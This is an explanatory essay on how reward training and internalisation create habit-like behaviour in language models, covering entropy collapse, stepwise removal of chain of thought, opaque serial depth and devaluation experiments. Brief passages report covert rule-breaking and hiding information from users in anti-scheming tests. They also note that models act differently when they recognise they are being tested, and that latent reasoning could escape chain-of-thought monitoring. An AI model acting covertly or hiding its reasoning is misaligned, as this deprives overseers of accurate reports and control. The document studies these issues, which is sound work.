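Both reward and repetition can strengthen a language model's behaviour. Under the simple policy-gradient rule, a reply that receives no reward does not change the policy. Supervised fine-tuning makes every reply in its data more probable, regardless of quality, so a model fine-tuned on its own old replies roughly follows the law of exercise. Both processes probably contributed to the goblins in the replies of OpenAI's models, since the company first rewarded them and then included replies containing them in later fine-tuning data.

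### A default that is costly to leave

An agent may also persist because departing from its usual behaviour carries a cost. Suppose it has a default policy, π₀, and chooses its actual policy π to maximise

expected reward − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is the average of log(π/π₀) over the actions the agent takes, and it is zero when the two policies are the same. The number λ sets the size of the penalty for departing from the default.

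With two actions, the best preference is x₀ plus the reward gap divided by λ, where x₀ is the default's preference for the first action. Suppose the customer-service program's default is to look things up 99% of the time, so that x₀ is 4.6, and direct answers now earn 1 more than lookups. If λ is 1, the best x is 3.6 and the program still looks things up 97% of the time. If λ is 0.1, the best x is −5.4 and it almost never looks things up. In the first case, the program keeps looking things up even though it knows the rewards accurately, because always answering directly would gain about 1 in reward but incur a penalty of 4.6.

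Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, let the default learn too, and charge for its complexity. Their agent maximises

expected reward − λ · [L(π₀) + L(π | π₀)]

L is a description length, the amount of information needed to specify something. The first term is the description length of the default policy. The second, measured by the KL divergence, is the extra information needed to specify the actual policy given the default. The two policies were neural networks of the same size with the same inputs, but noise added to the default network's connections made detail hard to keep. The default therefore came to contain the most frequent actions and little else.

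In one simulation, a cue indicated which of two places the agent should go to, and one place came up more often than the other. The full agent followed the cue, but its default network learned to ignore it. When the researchers removed the other network, the agent went to the more frequent place every time. In another simulation, the agent had to name the ink colour of a printed colour word. The default network read the word instead, and the two networks' policies differed most when the word and ink conflicted, which is also when people are slowest.

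The model also reproduces an effect of long training. The researchers rewarded an action for a while, then gave the reward regardless of what the agent did. Agents trained for longer took longer to reduce the action, because it had become part of their default and departing from the default was now penalized. Removing the default network weakened the effect, much as damage to the dorsolateral striatum keeps rats flexible. Moskovitz and colleagues chose well-known findings to model and reproduced the general patterns, not the exact numbers. This makes a good case that one principle could produce all of these findings, but it does not establish that brains work this way.

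Han, Doya and colleagues (2024), in *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, gave a simulated robot a related design. Four numbers, which they call an intention, guide its movements. The robot computes a habitual intention directly from what its camera shows. It also searches, over many rounds, for a goal-directed intention that should lead to a view matching an image of its goal. A KL penalty keeps the two close, and the robot acts on their weighted average:

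z = (z_h/σ_h² + z_g/σ_g²) / (1/σ_h² + 1/σ_g²)

The subscripts stand for habit and goal, and σ is the uncertainty of each intention. If σ_h is 0.5 and σ_g is 1, the habit gets 80% of the weight. This is a softer form of the rule that the less uncertain controller chooses the action. The robot also stops searching once the average is precise enough, so a precise habit largely determines the action and also shortens the deliberation.

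Han and colleagues trained robots to leave a T-shaped maze by the left exit, which gave more reward than the right one, and then removed the left exit's reward. Robots with 40,000 or 80,000 steps of training shifted markedly to the right exit within the first two trials, while those with 160,000 or 320,000 steps shifted less. The heavily trained robots were also slower to relearn over the longer run, mainly because their planner was slow to adapt. Habit mattered less because the robots' habitual intention became less certain after the reward changed, which gave planning more weight. Han and colleagues suggest that the planner may have adapted slowly because of the penalty tying it to the habit.

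Developers of language models often use the same kind of penalty in reward training, with a frozen copy of the model from before that training as the default. Because this copy never learns the rewarded behaviour, the penalty discourages new habits. In the models of Moskovitz and Han, the default keeps learning, so the penalty protects new habits once the default has learned them.

### Loss of variety in language models

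A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens at each step, but the first example's arithmetic has a close counterpart. Researchers measure how spread out the choice is by its entropy:

H = −(sum over tokens of p · log p)

For the customer-service program, the entropy H is 0.69 when p is 0.5, 0.33 when p is 0.9 and 0.008 when p is 0.999. Researchers get a single figure for a language model by averaging the entropy over the tokens of many replies. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) defines this average as policy entropy.

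Reward training often drives this figure down quickly. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) covers eleven models that its researchers trained with three algorithms and no KL penalty. Within the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual improvement. The relation between performance R and entropy fitted the curve

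R = −a · e^H + b

where a and b are constants. Performance would reach its ceiling, b − a, when the entropy is used up. The curve describes runs in which nobody intervened to protect entropy, so it is not a limit on what reward training can achieve.

According to *The Entropy Mechanism*, entropy falls when an update mainly raises the probability of tokens that are already likely, and rises when it mainly raises that of unlikely ones. In a fairly competent model, the likely tokens are usually the ones that lead to reward, so entropy keeps falling. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) adds that, unless entropy is controlled, it limits how large the training signal can be. This limit is the counterpart of the factor p(1 − p). A model that is nearly certain of its next token rarely samples an alternative, and learns little from reward when it samples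 the token it expected.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and the agent stopped exploring. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies three developer choices that affect how far entropy falls: how much a single update may change a token's probability, how much the training reuses replies from earlier versions of the model, and how varied the training data are. It traces the collapse in entropy mainly to tokens in replies that scored better than expected. In models with a more severe collapse, confidence also matched accuracy less closely.

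Entropy can also rise during training. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes training in which it grows so large that noise overwhelms the signal. In the run it examines, the model at first used varied words such as "wait" and "perhaps", but between steps 80 and 200 it settled into templates built on "so" and "let". Average entropy therefore doesn't fully measure variety, because a model can become more random overall while its ways of reasoning become more alike.

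Low entropy doesn't show that a behaviour is automatic in any of the four senses. A model can be nearly certain of every token in a long calculation and still need all of the steps to reach the answer. A new instruction can also immediately change an action the model was nearly certain to take, because it changes the context and therefore the probabilities. Low entropy does indicate that, in the same context, the model will try few alternatives that further reward could reinforce.

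### Few changed decisions

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, studied how reward training changes a model's weights. For each table of weights, they subtracted the values before training from the values after it. Each table of differences can be split into a sum of simple components, each of which responds to one pattern of input and produces one pattern of output. They kept only the strongest component from each table, scaled it up to the size of the whole change and added it to the original weights. The resulting model had on average about 99% of the fully trained model's accuracy on reasoning tests.

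That measure slightly overstates the effect, because the original model already gets some answers right. If training raises accuracy from 60% to 80%, a model that scores 79.2% has 99% of the trained accuracy but only 96% of the gain. The contrast with supervised fine-tuning is still sharp, because fine-tuning changed the weights ten to a hundred times as much and no single component captured its effect.

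Cai and colleagues also report that changing a few tokens in the model's reasoning was enough to make it perform about as well as the fully trained model. This is compatible with a large fall in entropy, because making a likely token even more likely lowers entropy but usually doesn't change the model's choice. The few choices that do change can matter a great deal. For example, a model that writes "wait" where it used to write "so" may go on to check a step it would otherwise have skipped.

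Reward can change whether an agent keeps thinking. Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, treat thinking as an action that earns no reward and changes only the agent's internal state. They prove that the best policy in their model never thinks. Reward is worth less the later it comes, so if thinking would lead the agent to a good action, a policy that takes that action immediately does better.

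Thinking can still be useful while the agent is learning. In one example, an agent starts somewhere in a row of ten positions with a reward at the right-hand end. The agent has two internal states, and a thinking step switches between them. Under its initial policy, it walks away from the reward in one state and towards it in the other. After one round of improvement, the agent thinks first and then walks to the reward. After four rounds, it walks directly when it is close to the reward and thinks first when it is far away, and after ten it no longer thinks.

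Reward thus first produces deliberation and later removes it. The agent can stop deliberating because it faces only ten positions and can learn the right move for each. A language model constantly receives questions it has never seen, and it has no ready answer for most of them. If the same pressure acts on language models, direct responses should replace reasoning first on the kinds of question that come up often.

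## How can step-by-step reasoning be trained into a direct response?

Developers can also remove the reasoning on purpose. They use a slow procedure, such as written steps, search or instructions, to get good answers, then train the model to give the same answers without it. This is called internalisation. The idea is older than language models. In 1959 the computer scientist Arthur Samuel described a checkers program that could score a position quickly, by adding up weighted features of the board, or more slowly, by looking a few moves ahead. The program adjusted the weights to bring the quick score closer to the look-ahead score.

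### Training a network on its own search

Anthony, Tian and Barber named the modern version expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). They applied it to Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. A search program explores many continuations of the game, and a network suggests which ones to try. Training shifts the network's suggestions towards the moves the search selected, the improved network guides the next search, and the cycle repeats.

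AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind (2017) introduced, learned in much the same way, starting from random play. Its network takes a position and gives a probability p(a) for each move a, along with an estimate v of who will win. The search then runs about 1,600 simulated continuations and returns most often to the moves that look best. If π(a) is the share of the search that went to move a, training adjusts the network to reduce

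(z − v)² − sum over a of π(a) · log p(a)

where z is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not. The second part is smallest when p matches π. A move that looked mediocre at first but good after the search therefore becomes more probable the next time the network sees a similar position.

Switching off the search shows how much of this strength the network has absorbed. With five seconds of search per move, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185. When it played the network's most probable move without searching, its rating was 3,055. A player with a 200-point Elo lead wins about three games in four. If the Elo formula holds over such a wide gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Even so, the network alone was rated close to AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015, which had a rating of 3,144 with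 its own search running.

### Removing the steps a few at a time

In a language model, the slow procedure is usually the chain of thought. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, first trained a model to write out its working, then deleted the working from the training examples a few tokens at a time as training continued. In their example, 12 × 34, the working is 48 + 360 and the answer is 408. They write numbers backwards, so 408 becomes 8 0 4, because that makes the problem easier for the model.

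| Stage | Working in the training example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | none | 8 0 4 |

At stage 3 the model no longer writes 48, but it still needs that number, or something equivalent, to get from 360 to 408. Its output at this stage starts partway through the calculation, and at stage 6 it contains only the answer.

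The model was GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million weights and was already old and very small in 2024. It trained on about 808,000 examples for each problem size.

| Digits in each number | Writing out the working | Trained on answers only | After stepwise removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 1% | 95% |
| 7 | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| 9 | 100% | 0% | 99% |

The models in the two right-hand columns produce the same kind of output, so the large difference between them comes from their training. On nine-digit problems, the stepwise model is also 11 times as fast as the model that writes out its working, which typically takes 246 tokens.

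On seven-digit problems, results were worse when the researchers deleted 16 tokens per pass through the data instead of the usual eight, and also when they deleted from the end of the working. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* describes an earlier method, which trains one model to imitate the internal activity of another that writes out its steps. This method reached 97% accuracy on four-digit problems but only 10% on five-digit ones. With 11-digit numbers, GPT-2 Small still needed some of the working, but with part of it removed, the model was right more than 70% of the time and ran four times as fast.

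The gains were smaller on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Mistral 7B, a larger model, scored 68% with written steps, 38% when trained to answer directly and 51% after stepwise removal. It therefore kept 13 of the 30 percentage points that written steps added. Phi-3 3.8B kept only 3 of 46 points. The word problems may have been harder to internalise because each needs its own procedure, whereas multiplication uses the same one every time.

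### Training on the answers alone

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, removed the intermediate text all at once instead of gradually. They ran Llama-2-70B-chat with a slow method on questions without known answers, then fine-tuned the same model on the final answers alone. To reduce errors on tasks with short answers, they ran the method several times on each question and kept only answers that were consistent enough.

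In the slow method, the model first rephrased the question if the task was to join the last letters of the words in a list or to track a coin through a series of flips. If the task was a trivia question that came with somebody's misleading opinion, the model first rewrote the question to remove the opinion.

| Task | Answering directly | With the slow method | Directly, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
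| Last letters | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Coin flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Trivia with a misleading opinion | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |

The last-letters model did much better than the procedure it learned from, partly because its training data was filtered by a majority vote over eight attempts, which is more reliable than a single attempt. Without this filtering, the trained model reached 87.5%. Another reason is that any practice at this task helps. When Yu and colleagues trained the model on its own direct answers, filtered in the same way, it reached 69.5%. The slow method's contribution is therefore better measured from 69.5% than from 30%. For coin flips, training on direct answers gave no improvement, so the whole gain on that task came from the slow method.

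The approach failed on complex mathematics that needs a chain of thought. According to The Decoder's *Distilling multi-step "System 2" reasoning into AI language models fails*, the researchers suspect that some tasks are too complex to answer directly. But removing the reasoning steps gradually helped Mistral 7B with school mathematics, so complexity can't be the whole explanation there. Deng and colleagues also used different models and 378,000 training problems with very short working, so it isn't clear how much of their success came from the gradual removal.

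Intuitive answers can also be better than analytical ones on some tasks. Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, trained models to prefer either intuitive or analytical answers to 2,000 questions. The models trained on analytical answers did better at arithmetic and symbol puzzles, while those trained on intuitive answers did better on common-sense questions. Both kinds of training answer were about 80 tokens long, so the experiment compares two styles of answering, both of which let the model work things out in text.

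### What makes a procedure easy to internalise

Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, give the idea an exact definition. Let h(x) be the model's direct answer to input x, and P(h)(x) the answer it reaches when it runs many times in a row, as it does when it writes a chain of thought. A model with new weights, h′, internalises the procedure if

h′(x) = P(h)(x) for every x

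and h′ takes less time. Real training rarely achieves this for every input, so they also give a looser definition, which only requires the average error on some given range of inputs to be nearly the same. Under the looser definition, the fast model and the slow one could make their mistakes on completely different questions.

In one set of experiments, small models received a counter's starting value and up to 25 numbers to add, and had to give the final value. The counter ran from 0 to n − 1 and then started again, like the hours on a clock. Models trained only on final values failed, while those that wrote down every intermediate value succeeded easily. After training that removed the intermediate values step by step, models with four layers often gave the right final value directly, and sometimes models with a single layer did too.

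For a fixed number of weights, making layers wider helped more than adding layers. (A layer's width is roughly how many numbers it can work on at once.) This suggests that the model does much of the work in parallel, rather than carrying out the old written steps one after another, each in its own layer.

Models had more trouble with counters when n was 11 or 13 than when it was 14, 15 or 16. Tsilivis and colleagues point out that a counter up to 12 splits into a counter up to 3 and a counter up to 4, which a model can run side by side, because the two remainders together determine the remainder for 12. A counter up to 11 does not split this way. They prove that a split counter needs a width no greater than one that grows with the sum of its parts, here 3 + 4 = 7, and conjecture that the smaller representation is also easier to learn. This is plausible for 14 and 15, but 16 doesn't split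 this way either, so something else must make it easier.

They also prove that internalisation can succeed where direct learning looks hopeless. Suppose the input is a row of 25 bits, and the answer is whether the number of ones among 12 particular bits is odd or even. The model isn't told which 12 bits matter. There are about 5.2 million possible sets, and a set with 11 of the 12 right predicts the answer no better than guessing. If the training examples also include running answers for the first relevant bit, then the first two, and so on, each running answer depends on only one more bit than the last, so the model has at most 25 candidates to consider at each step. Training then removes the running answers one by one. At each removal, the model can already compute the answer for the earlier bits and only has to add one more. For a simplified one-layer model, the proof shows that this process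 produces direct answers that are correct for every input.

The models in the counter experiments were much less reliable than models that wrote out every value when the numbers to be added came from an unfamiliar distribution that biased their total. In the two runs the paper plots in detail, accuracy on these sequences fell as more of the written steps disappeared. Tsilivis and colleagues think the simplified model in the proof avoids this problem mainly because part of it is fixed in advance, whereas a real model has to learn that part. A model that responds directly can therefore pass every test on familiar inputs and still be less reliable on unfamiliar ones than a model that writes out its reasoning.

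### How much fits into a single pass

A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. If a calculation needs more successive steps than those layers can perform, the model can't do it in one pass, however long it is trained. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure this limit by the longest chain of basic operations that must happen one after another without passing through readable text. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. Adding 1,024 numbers therefore takes ten steps, because they can be added in pairs, then the sums in pairs, and so on.

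For Google's Gemma 3 models, they calculate upper bounds from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for standard models:

depth ≈ L · (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d their width and S the length of the context in tokens, with the logarithms rounded up. A model with 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a context of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 4,920. Doubling the context adds only 60, whereas doubling the layers doubles the depth. The model can get around this limit by writing, because each token it writes goes back into the context and starts another pass. A 1,000-token chain of thought allows 1,000 passes in sequence.

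Sheffield and colleagues note that removing reasoning steps gradually does not make the model any deeper. A long procedure therefore has to be rearranged so that more of it happens in parallel. This works for multiplication because the products of individual digits don't depend on each other. Some other calculations apparently can't be rearranged this way. If you square a number, divide by a large number, square the remainder and continue like this a million times, nobody knows a general way to avoid doing the squarings in order unless you know the divisor's factors.

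The limit rules out some tasks, but models can also fail at tasks well within it. The formula gives GPT-2 Small a depth of about 800. Multiplying two 11-digit numbers takes far fewer successive steps if the work is well arranged, so the model probably had trouble with it because its width was limited or because that arrangement was hard to find.

Depth has also grown slowly. Among open models that write their reasoning in ordinary text, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000. They quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Yet models have become much better at answering without written reasoning. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of the Sheffield paper, tested models on fairly easy mathematics problems without letting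 them write any working. Claude Opus 4.5, which is no longer a frontier model, solved about half of the problems that would take a good school competitor three and a half minutes. The length of problem that models could solve half the time had been doubling roughly every nine months. A model estimated the human times, so the trend is more informative than the number of minutes. If depth has barely changed, most of the improvement must come from what models learn in training to do in each pass.

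New designs could raise the limit on how many steps a model can carry out without writing them down. A looped model sends its activity through the same layers several times before it writes anything, and a latent-reasoning model feeds its internal activity back in as input without turning it into words. Either could carry out a long series of steps that nobody can read, so a lack of written reasoning would no longer suggest that the calculation was short.

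### Training instructions into the weights

Developers can internalise instructions as well as calculations. In context distillation, which Askell and colleagues introduced in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), a model first answers with the instructions c in its context. Training then changes the weights so that the model gives the same probabilities without them, by reducing

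KL(π(· | c, x) ‖ π′(· | x))

averaged over many inputs x. Here π is the original model and π′ the one in training. Askell and colleagues did this with a long prompt of sample conversations that showed a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Snell, Klein and Zhong, in *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), extended the method to task instructions and to written working, including the working for adding eight-digit numbers.

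Users could remove OpenAI's instruction about goblins because it was in the context. After context distillation, the model would avoid mentioning goblins even without the instruction, and deleting text from the context would not change that. To identify the rule, someone would have to find it in the developer's records or infer it from the model's behaviour.

*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI method that also trains a text into a model's weights but keeps the reasoning. A model receives a difficult request along with the company's safety specification, which sets out what to refuse and what to help with, and writes a chain of thought that applies the relevant rules. A second model, also given the specification, scores the results. The researchers keep the good examples, delete the specification from the prompts and fine-tune on what remains,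 including the chain of thought. The model learns to recall the rules and reason about them without having them in the prompt. Reward training follows, in which the scorer is given the specification and the answer but not the chain of thought, so that the model has less incentive to write reasoning that merely looks good.

OpenAI's o1, which was trained in this way, resisted attempts to trick it into harmful answers better than GPT-4o did, and it also refused fewer harmless requests. The models differ in many other ways, so tests that left out parts of the training are more informative. Models given safety examples in only the fine-tuning or only the reward training scored between those given both and those given neither. Training on ordinary English requests also helped with requests in other languages and in simple codes.

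Apollo Research and OpenAI later used the method against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), the rate of covert actions across a large set of tests fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. However, the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition itself reduces covert actions, so the real improvement may be smaller.

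After deliberative alignment, a model's chain of thought often names the rule and explains how it applies, whereas a model trained by stepwise removal, distilled answers or context distillation may show only the result. However, the written reasoning may not be what determines the answer.

### Differences from human practice

In Anderson's proceduralisation, people also start with explicit steps and come to respond directly, and like models, they become faster. People make this change through practice alone. But a language model can write out the same multiplication a million times without getting quicker, because running the model doesn't change its weights. Someone has to train it on the results with the steps left out.

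The direct response may also work differently from the procedure it replaced. In Anderson's theory, the new rule does what the instruction did, with the content built in. But a one-layer model that gives the right count after a long series of additions has too few layers to go through the intermediate values in order, so it must have learned some other method. This may be why it fails on unfamiliar sequences. Logan's theory, in which practice builds up memories of individual cases, doesn't fit either, because there were far more possible sequences than training examples and the models correctly answered new sequences of the familiar kind.

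A model can also keep its slower method when it learns a faster one. AlphaGo Zero still searches during a game, although its network can choose a move without searching. Tsilivis and colleagues trained a single model on a mixture of examples with long, short and no written reasoning, each with a hint about how long the answer should be. The model learned to follow the hint, either answering directly or writing out every step, and it was more accurate on unfamiliar sequences when it wrote out the steps. A model trained with the steps gradually removed did not regain that accuracy when allowed to write them again.

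A developer can save a model's weights before training it to answer directly, then give both versions the same question and check where the direct answer differs from the reasoned one. People can't return to an earlier version of themselves, though they may also keep both the step-by-step and the direct route, as a practised driver can often still follow instructions.

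## Does a heavily trained agent keep acting when the action no longer pays?

A direct response does no harm while it still brings the same reward as before. When the outcome loses its value, a simple reward learner keeps acting, no matter how little it has trained, because its policy stores nothing about what an action produces. It therefore fails the devaluation test. Carvalho and colleagues explain that the action keeps its value even though the outcome has lost its own.

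An agent can learn to stop acting when an action no longer pays, without planning, if its input shows that the action has lost its value. Suppose a delivery robot's input includes whether the customer has cancelled the order, and training rewards it only for delivering orders that haven't been cancelled. The robot learns to stay put when an order is cancelled. If no customer had cancelled during training, the robot would still receive this input but would not have learned how to respond to a cancellation.

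A language model is better placed to stop, because its input is text and a developer can state in the context that points no longer count. Its training data contain many passages in which people stop doing something after learning that it is worthless, so the model may stop too. Whether it does depends on how strongly its training favours the old action, which only an experiment can show.

Simulated agents have reproduced the effect that overtraining has on rats, but their designers built in separate habit and goal-directed systems, as Han and colleagues did with their maze robots. In the simulations of *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, an agent trained for 40 trials changed its behaviour immediately after devaluation, while one trained for 240 did not. The agent in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*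 (Bao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looks up its habits in a memory drawn from 571 everyday human habits instead of learning them. These studies don't show whether reward creates a habit in a network without two built-in systems.

### A key that stops working

The closest evidence from language models concerns an action that stops working. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) examines how reward training changes a model's readiness to give up a familiar action after it fails. This differs from devaluation because the outcome keeps its value and the agent sees each failure.

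The task was a text puzzle in which obstacles such as a locked chest block the exit of a room. Each obstacle has two tools beside it, for example a key and a hammer. Normally the key opens the chest 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. Occasionally the lock has changed, and then only the hammer works. When the key fails, the message is always "nothing", so the agent can't tell whether it was unlucky or the lock has changed.

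If ν is the proportion of locks that have changed, then after k failures of the key, the probability that this lock is one of them is

b(k) = ν / (ν + (1 − ν) · 0.2^k)

With ν at 5%, this belief rises to 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. The key will work with probability 0.8 · (1 − b) and the hammer with probability b, so an agent with one attempt left should choose the hammer once b exceeds 44%. After one failure, the key has a 63% chance of working and the hammer 21%. After two, the key has a 35% chance and the hammer 57%. An ideal agent therefore tries the key twice and then switches to the hammer.

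The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games played by a scripted player. The player hedged by switching to the hammer with probability b(k), which was 57% after two failures. Because the researchers wrote every game, they knew exactly what the models had learned from and what the best choice was at each point, neither of which they would have known with an ordinary pre-trained model.

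They then trained the models with rewards. A model made several attempts at the same problem, and each attempt scored 1 if the agent left the room within a step limit and 0 otherwise. Training raised the probability of the attempts that scored above their group's average.

| Failures of the key | Ideal belief that the lock has changed | Model chooses the hammer before reward training | After reward training |
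|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% |
| 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% |

Before reward training, the models hedged almost exactly as the scripted player did. Afterwards, they used the hammer less when it was the worse bet and more when it was the better one. When locks change 30% of the time, the hammer is the better bet after just one failure, and its share in that case rose from 67% to 84%. On new problems, reward training closed 74% to 95% of the reward gap between the original models and the best possible play.

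Heavy reward for a familiar action does not by itself stop a model from responding to evidence that the action no longer works. The models did not keep using the key after it failed, even though it usually works and most rewarded games are therefore won with it. A policy can favour different actions in different contexts, and a chest that the key has just failed to open twice is a different context from an untouched chest.

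### When the alternative is rare

The result changed when the training games seldom showed anyone switching in time. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues added a second scripted player, who kept trying the key until it had failed four times, too late to matter in reward training. Giving this player more of the games made timely switches rarer. When timely switches were most common, the hammer appeared in one in 23 decisions after two failures, and the models learned to switch in 21 of 30 training runs. When it appeared in one in 232 or fewer, they learned to switch in none of 90 runs. In those 90 runs, reward training also strengthened the old response, cutting the small probability that the models had given the hammer by between a quarter and a half.

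This happens because the training method compares each attempt with the average of its group. If every attempt in a group fails, or every attempt succeeds, none beats the average and the model learns nothing from that group. It can learn to use the hammer only from a group in which at least one attempt uses the hammer and succeeds. Meanwhile, it keeps being rewarded for using the key on ordinary chests. Similarly, the customer-service program that almost always looked answers up could not learn that direct answers had become better until it gave one.

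Most runs learned to switch tools in every case tested or in none. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tested nine pairings of obstacle and tool, and counted a pairing as learned if the probability of switching tools after two or three failures rose by more than five percentage points. Of 210 runs, 138 learned none of the pairings, 53 learned all nine and 19 fell in between. The successful runs evidently learned something general, like "if the usual tool fails, try the other one". In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one obstacle during reward training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. The researchers suspect that all the pairings depend on a shared mechanism in the network, but they haven't examined the network to check.

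Which runs succeed looks like luck, but the odds are predictable. Let q be the chance that a single attempt at a changed lock switches in time and wins. A group of N attempts then contains at least one such win with probability

1 − (1 − q)^N

Adding this up over all the groups in a run gives the expected number of successful groups, which the researchers could calculate before reward training began. At about 35, a run had an even chance of learning to switch. The chance was about one in ten at 10 and about nine in ten at 80.

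The number of successful groups matters more than the number of successful attempts, because a second success in the same group adds little. If q is 1%, 256 attempts in a single group have a 92% chance of producing one successful group, while 256 attempts in groups of four produce 2.5 on average. In the experiment, the agent learned to switch in nine of ten runs with groups of four and in one of ten with groups of 256, although every run made 102,400 attempts. The runs with large groups covered only 400 problems. If one lock in twenty has changed, the hammer could earn a reward on only about 20 of those problems, which is too few for an even chance of learning to switch. When the same 400 problems were shown eight times each, the agent learned to switch in all ten runs.

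A response that no run had changed was therefore not permanent. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that had appeared in one in 232 decisions, close to the 15.1 predicted from the count. Based on the same count, a switch ten times rarer would need about 40 times the original training. Restarting worked poorly because it discarded progress towards the first successes. When the researchers split the same amount of training into eight fresh starts, three of ten attempts succeeded, compared with nine of ten for one continuous run.

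Across 910 runs with different learning rates, optimisers and model sizes, the number of successful groups always predicted the outcome better than the number of attempts or problems. But the figure of 35 is specific to this puzzle and training setup. Lower learning rates raised it two- to threefold, and a strong KL penalty for departing from the original model raised it by about half.

All the models were tiny, with at most 85 million weights and a language of 108 words. The researchers also tried OLMo-3-7B, an openly available model with real pre-training. After one failure, its final version switched 95% of the time when its prior preference for the usual tool was weak, and 74% of the time when that preference was strong. This difference is in the expected direction, but part of it existed before any failure. The model won only 60% of the normal games, mostly because it wrote replies that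 weren't valid actions, so the researchers could not train it with rewards. Nobody yet knows whether the count works for a model that can draw on general knowledge about tools and broken locks.

### A devaluation experiment for machines

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a test in which an action still produces its outcome, but the outcome is no longer worth having. They want to use the test to compare excess habit and weak goal-directed control as explanations of compulsion. Machines have an advantage over patients here because an experimenter can copy a machine exactly and give each copy a different history.

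In the experiment, an agent earns rewards by responding to cues. One copy trains briefly and an identical copy trains for a long time. The experimenter then devalues an outcome, either by telling the agent that the outcome is now worthless or by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without announcing it. The separate phase has to keep the outcome apart from the trained response, as the rat experiments did, or the agent could learn that the response earns nothing. The agent is then tested without feedback.

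If both copies stop responding, long training has not produced a habit. De Wit and colleagues found the same in people. If either copy keeps responding, three further results distinguish between the possible explanations for why.

| Test | Weak goal-directed control predicts | Excess habit predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Compare brief and long training | The agent responds for worthless outcomes after both | It does so only after long training |
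| Check whether the agent knows which response earns which outcome | Its knowledge is poor | Its knowledge is intact |
| Silence the pathway from cue to response | It still responds for worthless outcomes | It stops |

The silencing test resembles the experiments that switched off part of an overtrained rat's brain. If silencing the cue-to-response pathway makes the agent stop responding for the worthless outcome, its goal-directed control must have survived the training but been overridden. If silencing makes no difference, that pathway was not sustaining the behaviour. An agent that fits one column on some tests and the other column on the rest would match neither explanation.

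The two ways of devaluing the outcome could also give different results. An agent might stop when told that the outcome is worthless but continue after only experiencing the change. This would mean that it can use the information when the context supplies it, but that its own experience does not affect its choice. That would matter a good deal for the safety of a deployed agent, because often nobody is there to tell it that the outcome has lost its value.

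Unlike rats, language models are trained on text about habits, so a model might persist after long training because those texts say overtrained creatures do. Schulz and Scheuber therefore add a "told copy", which gets a description of the training history in its context but no training. If the told copy persists in the same way, the experiment can't distinguish a habit from an imitation of one. If it stops while the trained copy persists, training had an effect that the description did not, provided the told copy can use such descriptions on another task.

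They would also ask models from other developers to predict the results, and would not count a result as support for an explanation if those models predicted it correctly. This makes silencing the most informative test. It changes the network but not the text, so the text can't explain a change in behaviour.

Nobody has run this experiment, as Schulz and Scheuber acknowledge. Parts of it are clearly practical. In an earlier study, Schulz trained sixteen pairs of identical copies of a small language model. Both copies in a pair carried out the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. That copy later learned a new task faster in every pair. Silencing is much harder, because it requires a pathway that the experimenter can separate from the rest of the network, and in current models the two kinds of control, if they exist, are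 probably entangled. Without silencing, the experiment could still show whether long training makes a language model insensitive to devaluation, but it would provide much less evidence about the cause.

### Planning that nobody built in

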